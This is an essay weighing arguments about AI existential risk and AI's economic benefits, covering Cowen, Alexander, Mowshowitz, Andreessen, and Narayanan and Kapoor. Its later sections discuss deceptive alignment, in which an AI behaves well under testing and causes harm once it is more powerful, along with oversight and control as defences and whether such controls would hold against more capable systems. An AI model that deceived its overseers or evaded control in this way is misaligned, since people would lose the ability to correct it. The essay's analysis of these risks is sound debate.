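In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of the safe uncertainty fallacy. He had seen people reason this way about when powerful AI would arrive, taking "nobody knows when" to mean "not soon". AI then advanced faster than most of them expected.

Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and that ignorance would not be comforting. He says he has trouble identifying the strongest version of Cowen's argument, so he tries three.

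The first argument is that almost nothing ever kills humanity, so the base rate is very low, and uncertain arguments about AI are too weak to move anyone far from it. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and the earlier species disappeared each time, which suggests a rate of 100%. He says that people on the forum LessWrong call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

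Laplace's rule avoids answers of exactly 0% or 100%, but the two estimates remain about as far apart. After a hundred harmless inventions in a row, the rule gives a 1 in 102 chance (about 1%) that the next one kills everyone, while after twelve fatal successions in a row it gives a 13 in 14 chance (about 93%) that the next is fatal too.

Neither count is solid. Some of the earlier species in Alexander's list may have evolved into the later ones rather than been wiped out by them. The count of inventions is weaker evidence than it seems, because any civilization still around to do the counting will find that no invention has killed everyone. Choosing between the two counts means deciding whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or more like a rival, which is what the two sides disagree about. Still, Cowen's comparison with fire and the press is a real argument from past cases, and Alexander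 is right that the choice of cases needs a defense. Even the more optimistic count gives about a 1% chance of extinction, which is hard to describe as nothing to worry about.

The second reconstruction treats human extinction as one of, say, a hundred possibilities, and so gives it a 1% chance. Alexander lists possible endings for the starship story. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium, or they might be long dead or on their way to colonize Venus. Under this method, anyone could lower the estimated risk by adding more harmless endings to the list. The method assumes that the entries are equally specific and equally likely, which they obviously aren't.

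The third is a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with the early days of COVID-19, when, as he tells it, doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it *didn't* spread either. He accepts that a low starting estimate is sometimes right. For example, most substances don't cure cancer, so an untested one probably doesn't. But that inference rests on a long record of failed drugs, and starships have no such record.

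Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% and complains that Cowen gives no figure. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 10%. By using it, he can avoid saying that the risk is zero while still encouraging readers to treat it as zero.

### How the division of possibilities sets the answer

Near the end of his reply, Alexander makes a mistake much like the one he has just criticized. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" His rule also treats the possibilities as equally likely, but with two of them instead of the hundred in the second reconstruction.

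His own starship example shows the difficulty. Suppose someone knows nothing about the ship and so assigns equal probability to the options at each step.

| How the outcomes are divided | Chance that the aliens kill everyone |
|---|---|
| They kill everyone, or they don't | 1/2 |
| They kill everyone, they help us, or they ignore us | 1/3 |
| The ship is empty or has a crew; if it has a crew, they kill everyone or they don't | 1/4 |
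| One deadly ending and 99 harmless ones | 1/100 |

The aliens are the same in every row. The same trick can also raise the chance of a deadly ending. If the deadly ending in the last row is split into fifty methods of killing everyone, 50 of the 149 entries are deadly, and the chance rises to about a third.

The rule has a problem with the bloxors even without a longer list. "Bloxors are greeblic" and "bloxors are greeblic and plimmic" are both completely mysterious statements, so the rule gives each of them 50%. But the two can be equally probable only if a greeblic bloxor is certain to be plimmic as well, so someone who claimed to know nothing about bloxors would have to be certain of this.

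This slip only slightly weakens Alexander's criticism of Cowen. Alexander says his 33% estimate comes from long thought about AI, not from the rule, and he could limit the rule to statements whose words mean nothing to the listener. But a radical agnostic who followed the rule literally would put the chance of extinction from AI at 50%, higher than his own estimate. A range from 0 to 1 expresses complete ignorance better, and it supports neither calling the risk "distant" nor putting it at 50%.

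The same arithmetic shows an ambiguity in Cowen's remark that all specific scenarios are unlikely. Suppose there are a thousand detailed scenarios for the future of AI, each with a probability of 0.1%. The total risk of extinction is 0.2% if two of them end in extinction and 20% if two hundred do. Every scenario is unlikely in both cases, so we can't infer the total risk from the remark.

People who expect disaster can also reach their conclusion by counting possible outcomes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in a reply to Cowen that a true agnostic should consider all the possible arrangements of matter, or all the possible kinds of mind, and notice that humans would find most of them worthless or hostile. But developers train systems on human writing and select for behavior that people like, rather than picking a mind at random, so counting the possible results of that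 process might give a very different proportion. Whether such training succeeds depends on how AI works, which can't be learned by counting possible minds.

In his main argument, which doesn't depend on counting, Mowshowitz expects that something more intelligent than people, which works faster and can copy itself, will end up in control of the future once someone gives it a goal. He thinks this would happen by many routes, so doubts about any one route hardly matter. He uses fire as a counterexample to the idea that no one can predict a radical technology. An early human could not have foreseen steam engines, but might reasonably have guessed that people with fire would spread and come to dominate other animals. The example answers the claim that uncertainty about details rules out every broad forecast, but it does not show that his own forecast is correct.

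### The missing comparison

In his reply, Alexander never mentions Cowen's claim that there is no stable status quo to preserve. He quotes Cowen's essay at length, but skips from the passage on distant possibilities to "So we should take the plunge", leaving out the paragraphs in between on the end of stability, the benefits of AI and the rivalry with China. Without them, Cowen appears to be arguing from ignorance alone.

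The omitted argument is better than the one Alexander attacks. In asking about the plane, the critic assumes that the passenger can stay safely on the ground. If the airport is flooding, staying is also dangerous, and the passenger needs to compare the two risks. Likewise, a world without advanced AI could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and AI might help prevent either.

But a flood doesn't make the plane airworthy. Let *a* be the chance of a permanent catastrophe if AI development goes ahead at full speed, and *b* the chance if it goes more slowly. Let *L* be the loss from such a catastrophe and *B* the benefits that a slower pace would forgo. On a simple expected-value comparison, going ahead at full speed is better only if

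$$B > (a-b)\,L$$

Cowen's point about stability shows that *b* is greater than zero. His recommendation also requires that *a* not be much larger than *b*, or that the benefits be large enough to make up for the difference. This unstated premise is a forecast about the long-term effects of AI under two different policies, and a radical agnostic has no way of making it.

Mowshowitz, unlike Alexander, responded to this part of the essay. He answered the plane question by saying that if everyone has to fly eventually, we should work on making planes safer first. He agreed that nobody could keep the world as it was, and he had no hope of preventing GPT-5, the successor to OpenAI's newest model at the time. But he rejected the step from "AI is coming" to "nothing we do about it matters". Many policies lie between a permanent halt and full speed, such as testing requirements or a delay before companies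 train the largest models. When Cowen warns about what will happen "if we do nothing", he counts all of these as doing nothing.

Cowen's support for alignment research is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no one can foresee AI's effects. To fund a project because it is constructive, he must think it is more likely to help than to harm. That forecast is modest and probably reasonable. But if he can make it about a research grant, someone else may be able to make it about a safety test required by law, and agnosticism alone is no reason to accept the grant and reject the test.

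The argument about China is different because it could hold even if the estimated risk were very high. Mowshowitz illustrates this with numbers that he stresses are not his own. Suppose that everyone has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly, and a 75% chance if China builds it first. If those were the only two options, it would make sense for America to hurry. Someone who takes this view should say openly that the risk is 50% and that the alternative is worse. The rivalry is no reason to think that the risk itself is small. The argument also depends on forecasts of how the Chinese government would respond to an American slowdown and whether the two countries could reach an agreement, and these are as open to doubt as other forecasts in international politics.

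### What an empiricist can conclude

One defense of Cowen draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn about causes and effects only from experience. Nobody could work out by reasoning alone that fire burns. Similarly, the argument goes, someone who has never observed a superintelligent machine cannot deduce what one would do. A second lesson, from Hume's history of England, is that events depend on so many circumstances that single-cause theories usually fail. On this view, Cowen was right to bring up politics and China where others discussed only the technology.

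This is a good reason to distrust long chains of reasoning, and it applies well to some arguments for near-certain doom. But it leads to a milder conclusion than Cowen's recommendation to go ahead with AI development. According to the defense, people who are confident about AI catastrophe should be less so and give more weight to experiments on real systems. The defense is also explicit that uncertainty is no reason to ignore AI safety.

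One reader of this defense pointed out that greater uncertainty should raise the lowest estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk below 0.5% but thinks there is a more than 10% chance that future evidence will justify an estimate above 5%. These positions conflict, because 10% of 5% is already 0.5%. Someone whose estimate is close to zero must therefore be confident that no worrying evidence will turn up, and an empiricist should be slow to claim that.

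Another reader suggested a more direct argument from empiricism for building advanced AI. If people can learn about advanced AI only by observing it, they have to build it to find out how dangerous it is. This approach works well only for failures that people can survive and study. A catastrophe could leave nobody to learn from it, so the advice depends on the dangerous failures giving some warning first. The reader seems to have seen this problem, and added that advanced AI might have to be built under stricter regulation.

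### Cowen's later statements

Since 2023 Cowen has kept to his recommendation but relied less on agnosticism. A few weeks after the essay, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he linked to a conversation in which, according to its description, he argues that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. This argument is about liberty and the burden of proof, and it might justify opposing restrictions without predicting that AI will be safe.

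He has turned his claim that there is no status quo to keep into a forecast about AI itself. In an August 2026 column for The Free Press, he recalled a friend asking what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance. His answer was "Not much", because the technology had cleared many major hurdles and had a clear path ahead. He has also become more specific about the benefit to America. In *AI With a Western Soul*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Long Game, he said that if everyone ends up using AI systems with a Western outlook, that would arguably be the greatest victory for soft power in history.

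He also makes confident forecasts about the economy. Fortune (2026) quoted him in May as saying that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", though it would change most jobs. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces a description of a Cowen keynote, which says human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect, so that growth is about 2.5% a year instead of 2%. He may count these as short-term predictions, which his essay allowed, but they are far from radical agnosticism about a technology he had compared to fire.

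Cowen stated his underlying view most clearly in an argument about investing. He had challenged people who worry about AI to bet on their beliefs by buying put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall far enough. The journalist Tom Chivers answered that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small but real chance that it would kill everyone. A bet against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen replied that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, would include a period of visible trouble in which people could cash in the options. He suggested that the worriers don't buy them because deep down they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all", which he called "words to live by".

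The bet is a weaker test of belief than Cowen makes it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to bet on rising prices, including shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. This fits their view that AI will become extremely powerful before it becomes deadly. Someone who expects shares to soar until a sudden catastrophe can have a high p(doom) and no reason to buy put options. Cowen's answer requires a forecast of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, including the warning signs and the time left to spend the money, but his essay had said that no one could foresee such things. Even if the worriers were secretly calm, that would be only weak evidence about AI.

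### Signs of a hidden default

Reversing an argument's recommendation is a quick test for a missing premise. "No one can foresee these futures, so we should go ahead" sounds reasonable to many readers, but "no one can foresee these futures, so we should stop" follows just as well. If an argument reads equally well both ways, the author has assumed what to do when the outcome is unknown, and a reader can look for that assumption in the sentences around the word "so".

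The assumption often shows in how an author describes the two possible outcomes. In his essay, Cowen calls existential risk a "distant possibility" but answers "absolutely" to the question of whether AI brings positives. Both are claims about an unknown future, but only the first sounds like speculation. Words such as "distant", "speculative" and "far-fetched" deserve particular suspicion when they come without a number or range. People who favor restrictions often use an equally vague phrase, "we can't rule it out".

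It also helps to check which policy the author treats as doing nothing, because supporters of that policy usually don't have to show that its consequences are acceptable. Cowen describes holding AI back as doing nothing. Someone on the other side might say that a pause merely keeps things as they are, although a pause would need inspectors and penalties, and would delay any good the technology might have done.

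The last sign is a shift from doubt about specific events to a conclusion about the overall outcome. An author may begin by saying that nobody could have predicted Lenin from the printing press, and end by saying that the press was worth having, without acknowledging that the second claim relies on hindsight.

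## Testing forecasts of AI's benefits by the same standard

Cowen expects AI's good effects to outweigh the bad considerably, but he puts no number on either. Other people's numerical forecasts of the benefits range from a gain too small to notice to an economy that doubles every few years. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that risk estimates vary widely, lack a good reference class and an agreed theory, and come from forecasters whose skill is untested and who may be biased. These objections barely weaken the smallest benefit forecasts, but they apply almost fully to the largest.

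### From 0.7% in a decade to 30% a year

In 2023, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. A year later the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu arrived at about 0.7% over ten years for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. He multiplied four numbers. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade. On these tasks they would save 27% of the labor cost, and labor makes up about 57% of the total cost:

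$$0.20\times 0.23\times 0.27\times 0.57\approx 0.007$$

Anyone with better evidence can replace one of the four numbers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) offers a replacement based on experiments in which professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Those with AI were 1.81 times as productive as those without it, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. At that rate, people with AI would be about 2.75 times as productive after five years, halfway through the decade.

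| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 | New experiments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those that firms automate | 23% | 100% |
| Gain on each automated task | 27% lower labor cost | 175% more output per hour |
| Labor's share of cost | 57% | 57% |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.7% | 20% |

Part of this gap looks like an artifact of entering the wrong figure into Acemoglu's formula. The formula takes the share of time saved, which can never exceed 100%, but the published 20% appears to come from using the 175% increase in productivity. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the original time, so saves 64%. Entering 64% instead gives a total of about 7%, still ten times Acemoglu's result.

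*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects a total gain of only 1.5% by 2035.

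Karger and colleagues also ran their own survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast among their 69 economists was for the US economy to grow 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% and 1.7%, respectively. They then asked the economists to assume that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists raised their median for the late 2040s only to 3.5%, while people working in AI companies and AI policy forecast 5.3%. The economists' most common reason was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

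The most extreme forecasts of AI's benefits are of explosive growth. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines this as 30% a year, ten times the average for the world economy since 1900. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews how it might happen. Today, a richer economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI could do the work, the economy could quickly add AI workers too. The extra output would pay for still more of them, and some would do research that made all the others more productive.

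In a stripped-down version, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, *Y*:

$$g = c\,Y^{\varepsilon}$$

Here *c* is a constant and ε measures how strongly a larger economy speeds up its own growth. If ε is zero, growth stays at 3% forever. If ε is 1, growth reaches 30% once the economy is ten times larger. To reach 30%, the economy must become a hundred times larger if ε is 0.5, and ten billion times larger if ε is 0.1. Nobody has measured ε for an economy run by AI workers, because no such economy exists. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labor.

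### Comparing the spread with that of p(doom)

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares a high and a low forecast of AI's effect on growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Acemoglu's study implies that AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year to a GDP trend of 2.07%. AI therefore adds about 28 percentage points in the first forecast, more than 230 times as much as in the second. If each rate lasted ten years, the economy would grow to 13.8 times its present size in the first case and 1.242 times in the second. It would grow to 1.227 times on the trend alone, so the extra output from AI differs by a factor of nearly 900.

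By this measure the gap is at least as wide as the hundredfold gap in the 2022 risk tournament. But the forecasters there gave different probabilities for the same event, while Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner estimated the size of the effects of different technologies. Acemoglu had in mind roughly the AI of 2024, and Aschenbrenner an AI that nobody had built, so both estimates could be right.

A fairer comparison uses the *probability* of a transformed economy. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the economists in the survey collectively gave only about a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year in the late 2040s, so their chance of 30% growth must be smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of even odds assumes a different condition and has a later deadline, but much of the gap is disagreement about an unprecedented event, as it is with p(doom).

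The disagreement about modest gains is easier to work on. The nearly thirtyfold gap in the table above comes from two inputs to a formula that both sides accept, how much time AI saves and how many firms find it worth using, and researchers can measure both. The two sides share no such formula for p(doom) or the long-run economy. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy comes mostly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and less from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

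### Precedents, track records and interests

Modest forecasts of AI's benefits have a decent reference class. The computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added about 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and the surveyed economists' forecasts imply about half that acceleration by 2030. Explosive growth has one precedent, the Industrial Revolution, which raised the growth rate about tenfold but over a much longer period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. The Industrial Revolution is a reason to take the possibility of another acceleration seriously, much as the extinction of other species is a reason to take AI risk seriously, but neither precedent is enough to establish a probability.

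Track records don't help much either. The survey's forecasts for 2030 will be the first that anyone can score. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, which may be a reason to expect more capable AI than they do, but it is little evidence of what such AI would do to GDP.

The self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspected among AI researchers would inflate forecasts of benefit too. Some optimists also have a financial stake in AI. TIME reported that a fund run by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the most prominent optimists, backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. His investments don't make him wrong, but a reader who discounts a safety researcher's p(doom) because the researcher's job depends on the danger should also discount an investor's forecast of a boom.

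### Andreessen's two standards

In two essays published in 2023, Andreessen held claims about AI's risks to a much stricter standard than claims about its benefits. In the first, on the website of his firm, a16z, he called the fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific" and asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complained that the people he was criticizing mostly answered that he couldn't prove it won't happen. Later in the same essay, he wrote that AI, if allowed to spread, "may cause the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time".

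He doesn't say what would falsify his forecast of a boom, and he gives no date or growth rate for it. If the boom failed to come, he could reply that governments hadn't let AI spread. Even if they had, he could reply that he had only said "may". On jobs he drops the "may" and writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

His evidence is that more intelligent people tend to do better in nearly every part of life, and that human intelligence produced science, medicine and industry. He expects more intelligence to produce more of all three. This is a good reason to expect AI to be useful, but a weaker reason to expect a record boom, because it applies a comparison between people to machines that might replace them. People who fear superintelligent AI also start from the premise that intelligence is powerful.

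Four months later Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths a form of murder. For some uses of AI, one can check whether delay leads to more deaths. He mentions car crashes, and if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that keeps them off the road does lead to more deaths. Crash records would allow a rough estimate of how many.

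But "any deceleration" also covers a six-month safety test before a company releases a new model. To know how many deaths the test would cause, one would have to know what the model would have cured, whether something else would have delayed the cure by six months anyway, and how many people the untested model would have hurt. Fortune (2023) raised the last point in its reply, asking about the lives AI could "just as theoretically end".

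His claim could also rest on expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI had even a 1% chance of preventing nearly all of those deaths, a law that delayed it by a year would lead to close to 600,000 additional deaths in expectation. The arithmetic is correct, but this is the kind of argument that Narayanan and Kapoor compared to Pascal's wager. Anyone who rejects such arguments about extinction because the probability is tiny can't rely on a tiny probability that AI will cure nearly everything.

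### Unfalsifiable doom and undated abundance

The three founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all jobs, have made a more careful argument of this type. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The founders ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about today's systems, rather than for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist. They call the book's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because, in their view, it makes no such predictions. They also object that the book relies on parables and analogies.

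A month earlier, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, had called a tenfold increase in GDP a "very conservative estimate" of what full automation could do. They also wrote that advances in medicine could reverse aging, but gave no dates for either. At 3% a year, the world economy would grow tenfold in about 78 years without AI, and at 30% it would take about nine years, so a forecast of tenfold growth with no date rules out very little.

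Their picture of life after full automation also rests on an analogy. In Qatar, migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions, and the founders expect humanity to live similarly on the work of trillions of machines. This assumes that the machines will be as manageable as Qatar's migrant workers, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. In another essay that October, *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued for speeding automation up. One of their reasons was that it would bring an age of invention that "has no precedent", so by their own account the forecast has no reference class.

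They could correctly answer that they have a theory. Erdil and Besiroglu had set out the mechanisms of explosive growth two years before and weighed nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, which is more than most optimists do. But to pass the test they set for Yudkowsky and Soares, the theory would have to predict something about *today's* economy that Acemoglu's approach does not, and neither October essay contains such a prediction.

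A commenter on their review of the book said that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. The same excuse for lacking empirical evidence applies to forecasts of explosive growth, because that growth can't start until AI can replace most workers. It seems reasonable to accept the excuse in both cases or in neither.

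### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is harder to accuse of a double standard because he takes forecasts of both AI's benefits and its risks seriously. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology and medicine that people would otherwise make in 50 to 100. He has also warned for years that the same technology could cause a catastrophe. Both forecasts rest on the premise that AI will become far more capable.

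Being consistent doesn't make his benefit forecast reliable. Medicine has never had a decade like the one he predicts, and his company sells the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, associate the prediction with a view that often ignores the obstacles between an invention and its effects. Their main example is clinical trials. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but doesn't speed up testing, the drug arrives after 8.4 years instead of 12.

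Amodei had considered this problem, and he expects AI to design better drugs, whose effects would show up in shorter trials. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions should look for ways to make trials faster. They therefore disagree largely about how far testing times can fall, and anyone can track those times from year to year. A run of major drugs that get through trials in two years would be good evidence for Amodei's forecast. Like many p(doom) figures, his forecast is so far an informed guess about a kind of AI that didn't exist when he wrote.

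### What yearly measurement can support

Someone who opposes restrictions can reasonably reply that researchers can measure AI's present benefits, compare them with similar benefits from earlier technologies, and collect new data each year, none of which they can do for extinction.

The reply is right about single tasks, as the experiments with consultants and analysts show, but it holds less well for whole economies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use had raised labor productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, a sevenfold range for an effect that had already occurred.

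Official statistics don't yet show clearly whether AI is raising productivity. US productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. For the third quarter alone, the annualized rate was 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the official release did not explain the changes. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) describes growth as consistent since the pandemic, so it began before ChatGPT came out. AI may be contributing by now, but these figures don't separate its effect from other causes.

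A small effect could stay hidden for a very long time. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and that AI adds μ points a year. For average growth to have a 95% chance of coming out above the old trend, the number of years must be

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645}{\mu}\right)^{2}$$

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points would take about 550 years to detect in growth data. The OECD's lower estimate of 0.4 points would take 17 years, and its upper estimate of 1.3 points about two. Even then, economists would know only that something had raised growth, and would still have to work out whether it was AI. The case for modest benefits therefore rests mainly on experiments and the record of earlier technologies, which are a respectable basis for it.

 

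None of this evidence tests the forecasts of transformation. Electric power had almost no visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around it. Unremarkable figures in 2026 therefore don't rule out a huge effect later. Good figures wouldn't establish that one is coming, nor would they refute pessimists such as Yudkowsky, who has said he expects growth to stay at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead".

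A forecast like Aschenbrenner's is easier to test than a forecast of extinction, because it has a date and people will be alive to check it. If growth in 2030 is 2.5%, they will know he was wrong. But the forecast hasn't been tested yet, so a government that relies on it in 2026 is relying on the judgment of the person who made it.

Someone who expects only modest benefits from AI avoids the charge of selectivity. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position, and they doubt a sudden utopia for much the same reasons they doubt a sudden catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* they predict that AI's economic effects will build up over decades, as electricity's did, and they offer this as the median outcome without attaching probabilities. In their 2026 essay with Bommasani they call advanced AI transformative, but they still expect the speed of human and organizational change to determine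 how quickly this transformation happens.

To be consistent, people who reject forecasts of AI risk because the uncertainty can't be quantified must also reject forecasts of AI's benefits that have the same problem. They can still argue that a licensing law would delay useful software, weaken competition and perhaps keep some safer cars off the road, but not that it would prevent a cure for aging or a tenfold rise in GDP.

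## Testing forecasts that AI is safe by default or that acceleration does no harm

Someone who expects only modest benefits from AI can still oppose a licensing law because it would delay useful software. The delay is a good reason to reject the law only if the law would prevent little harm. That might be true because AI will be safe enough without the law, or because slowing AI down doesn't make it safer. Both claims are forecasts about a technology with few precedents, and Narayanan and Kapoor have made a version of each.

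### Why AI might stay safe without special measures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will keep control of advanced AI, mainly because of market forces. They argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety results and lost its license. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. They think safety helped cause these different outcomes. That seems plausible, though three companies in one industry are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator stepped in.

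They think the market is sometimes not enough, and they want regulation in those cases. In garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines, companies competed by skimping on safety until regulators made them bear the costs. Social media companies have faced little pressure because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Commercial incentives therefore work best when customers can see the harm, know who caused it and buy from someone else.

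An existential catastrophe meets none of these conditions. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by taking a 1% risk of destroying the world. The most it can lose is its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion and the gamble looks profitable. Its owners and staff would die too, which gives them a powerful reason to be careful, but only if they believe the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very large company could "take down civilization with it", so they want to keep AI companies from becoming that powerful.

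They also expect gradual deployment to expose dangerous systems early. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips if it takes the order literally. Its owner will then shut it down, long before anyone puts a similar system in charge of something important. This argument is a good answer to the fear that a clumsy machine that takes orders too literally will end up running the world.

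It is a weaker answer to the fear of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during tests and causes harm once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, which developers can address by looking inside a system, using other AI to detect lies and setting up several layers of defense. Their view amounts to a forecast that detection will keep up with deception, and nobody has a long record from which to judge that forecast.

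Human control is supposed to catch whatever gets past the market and the early tests. It includes audits, automatic shutoffs and the computer security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires. Engineers have used such methods on ordinary software for decades, so there is good evidence that they reduce accidents, but much less that they would work on a system more capable than the people who designed the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with another forecast, that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them.

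They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers estimated about a 2% chance that it would hit Earth in 2032, and further measurements later resolved the question. But if the risk from AI is only possibly zero, we don't know that AI is safe. The astronomers could at least estimate how unlikely a collision was, because they had measured the asteroid's orbit.

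Narayanan and Kapoor have since distanced themselves from the simplest version of the forecast. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they write that "we don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". They were discussing hospitals, schools and power grids, which they think need much better defenses against cyberattacks.

### Four ways for humanity to survive

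People who doubt AI risk often ask how exactly AI would destroy humanity, and find each answer far-fetched. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how exactly humanity would survive. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
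- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has its own difficulty. For a technical plateau, progress would have to stall despite huge investment in a field that keeps advancing. A ban would need the cooperation of rivals who each gain by breaking it. A serious accident might persuade them, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that air pollution kills about seven million people a year without leading to comparable bans. Alignment has to hold even though AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist being controlled. Oversight has to work for a very long time. If it has an independent 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance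 of at least one disaster in a thousand years is about 63%.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, all of which must fail before humanity is destroyed. Let *s*₁ be the chance of a technical plateau, *s*₂ the chance of a ban if there is no technical plateau, and so on, with each chance assuming that the earlier layers have failed. Then

$$P(\text{doom})=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

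They work this out for several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The formula gives a simple check on anyone who claims that AI is safe, because a person can't be very confident of survival while doubting every particular way it could happen. If the most promising story has a chance *s*, the chance of destruction is at least (1 − *s*)⁴. To keep that below 5%, a person must give at least one story a chance of about 53% or more, and to keep it below 1%, about 68% or more.

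Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on oversight and don't expect aligning models to be the main defense. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, and they oppose bans. They also think AI won't far outperform people who use AI, which makes oversight more plausible because the overseers would never fall too far behind. Evidence about how well people control today's systems therefore matters more to their forecast than evidence about how well those systems' goals match ours.

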